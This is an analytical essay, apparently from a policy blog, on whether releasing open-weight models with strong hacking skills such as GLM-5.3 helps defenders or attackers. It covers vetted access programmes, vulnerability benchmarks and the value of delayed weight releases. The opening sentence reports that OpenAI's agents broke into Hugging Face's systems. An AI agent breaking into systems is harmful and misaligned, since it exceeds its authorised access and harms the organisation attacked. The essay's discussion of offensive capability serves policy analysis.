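After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on leading American models had kept them from helping. An investigator may need to show a model the attacker's commands and ask what they do, but someone preparing an attack might ask the same thing. Safeguards can't easily distinguish between these users from the text of the request alone.

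Hugging Face could download GLM-5.2 and use it without anyone's approval. It could also run the model on its own machines, which matters when the evidence contains passwords or customers' data. But GLM-5.2 was a much weaker attacker than GLM-5.3, so the case supports having some capable open-weight model more than it supports publishing each stronger one.

Closed developers can respond by giving verified defenders a less restricted model. OpenAI does this through its Daybreak programme, which Calif's work on PHP2Shell came out of. The vetting is strict, though, and an organisation that has just discovered a break-in can't wait weeks for approval, so it would have to apply in advance.

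Some defenders also worry about depending on a closed provider in normal times. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini say that Hacktron wants an alternative in case governments restrict exports of a model or its developer quietly makes it worse at security work. They find quiet restrictions more annoying than open refusals because users can't tell why the model is failing.

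Pedhapati and colleagues tested eight models on Fider, a small web application whose maintainers had recently fixed 15 flaws. The maintainers published the fixes after the models' stated training cutoffs, so the models shouldn't have seen them. Open-weight models found fewer flaws than the best closed ones, but the researchers describe the gap as narrow.

Together with the PHP2Shell test, this suggests that open-weight models are closer to the best closed models at finding flaws than at attacking well-defended systems. Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 fit this pattern. It would help defenders, who need to find flaws but rarely need to build a complete attack. The pattern may not last, since GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score for building attacks after about two months of further training.

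### Lambert's prediction

OpenAI was among the companies that signed the July letter against restricting open models. Its president, Greg Brockman, still responded to GLM-5.3 on 17 August by warning that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". A company can believe that and oppose legal restrictions, but it then has to explain what else should reduce the danger.

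The case that releasing weights helps defenders would look weaker if defenders rarely used open-weight models, or if vetted access to closed models would have served them just as well. More incidents like the one at Hugging Face would strengthen it, particularly ones in which defenders asked for vetted access and didn't receive it in time.

Anthropic claims that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do. The best evidence would come from seized servers and investigations of break-ins. The claim would look exaggerated if investigators kept finding stolen accounts for closed services or attacks that people had written by hand, and it would look right if they kept finding altered copies of GLM-5.3 used by people who had never managed such attacks before.

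Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, predicted in the weeks before Black October that the harm would be limited. He argued that even if Mythos Preview's weights had accidentally become public in April, "the world would have been more or less fine". He expected more incidents and an acceleration of existing risks, but not the disaster he thought others were predicting. By then GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible effect.

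Lambert (2026) revisited his prediction on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stands by it but says he is nervous about it and isn't a security expert. He thinks he should have defined "fine" more precisely, and he now expects an expensive and difficult change in how the industry handles software. He distinguishes between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down. He also points out that the Firefox exploit Epoch AI built would cause harm only if an attacker put it on a website and people visited it.

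By that standard, long failures of public infrastructure would be evidence against his view if investigators traced them to open-weight models. Britain's precautionary shutdowns don't meet it, but they show that a flaw can cause serious harm without a successful attack. That harm is easy to miss if we count only break-ins.

The release of GLM-5.3's weights can't show what a similar release in April would have done, because defenders had about twenty weeks between Mythos Preview's announcement and that release. In that time, those with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Lambert could therefore argue that the month after GLM-5.3's release was quiet because the danger was small, while Anthropic could credit the defenders' head start.

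Researchers could partly separate these explanations by running GLM-5.3 on the April and September versions of the same programs. If it could exploit many more flaws in the April versions, the work done in between mattered. If it did about equally well on both, the head start made little difference, and Lambert's explanation would be more plausible. The test would not show how many users had installed the September versions.

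### What a delay can buy

OpenAI tried a much longer delay in 2019. It announced GPT-2 in February but published only the smallest version at first, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the largest in November. The delay gave researchers time to study possible misuse and ways of detecting machine-written text. But readers couldn't install a software patch to protect themselves from misleading text, and other people were building similar models in the meantime.

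A delay can achieve more in software, because a flaw that everyone has fixed is gone. The difficulty is the time this takes. Suppose that defenders need 90 days on average to fix a flaw and install the fix, and that they finish at a steady rate. The share who have finished after τ days is

$$1 - e^{-\tau/90}$$

After two weeks, this is 14%. After twenty weeks, roughly the head start that Mythos Preview's users had on GLM-5.3, it is 79%.

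The 90 days is an assumption, but the real cases suggest that two weeks is short. For Firefox, which updates itself, Xiao and colleagues found a median of 19 days between a public fix and the release containing it. PHP users waited about eleven weeks after Calif's first exploits for an official fix. Plex had released its fix more than two months before the attacks began, but attackers still found servers without it.

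The two weeks therefore gave Z.ai enough time to test the model with partners, scan some important projects and improve the safeguards on its own service, but were too short for most users to receive fixes for the flaws those scans found. The 2,400 flaws on Z.ai's list were found by several GLM models, some of which had been in use for longer, so part of that work may have been finished by the time the weights came out.

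A delay also loses its value if another developer publishes a similar model first. That doesn't seem to have happened to Z.ai. Kimi K3 was already public, but it was much weaker at building exploits, scoring 32.2% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests. Withholding GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks kept others from running a model with this new ability privately, though paying customers could use some of the ability under supervision.

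Z.ai had also announced roughly when the delay would end. A developer could instead wait until maintainers had shipped fixes for the most serious flaws its model had found. This would tie the delay to its purpose and give the developer a reason to help pay for the repairs. But one understaffed project could then hold up the release for months, and a developer that waited for every user to update would never release the weights, since most PHP installations run versions that no longer get official fixes. The developer would have to decide how many machines could still be exposed when it published the weights, which it couldn't take back.
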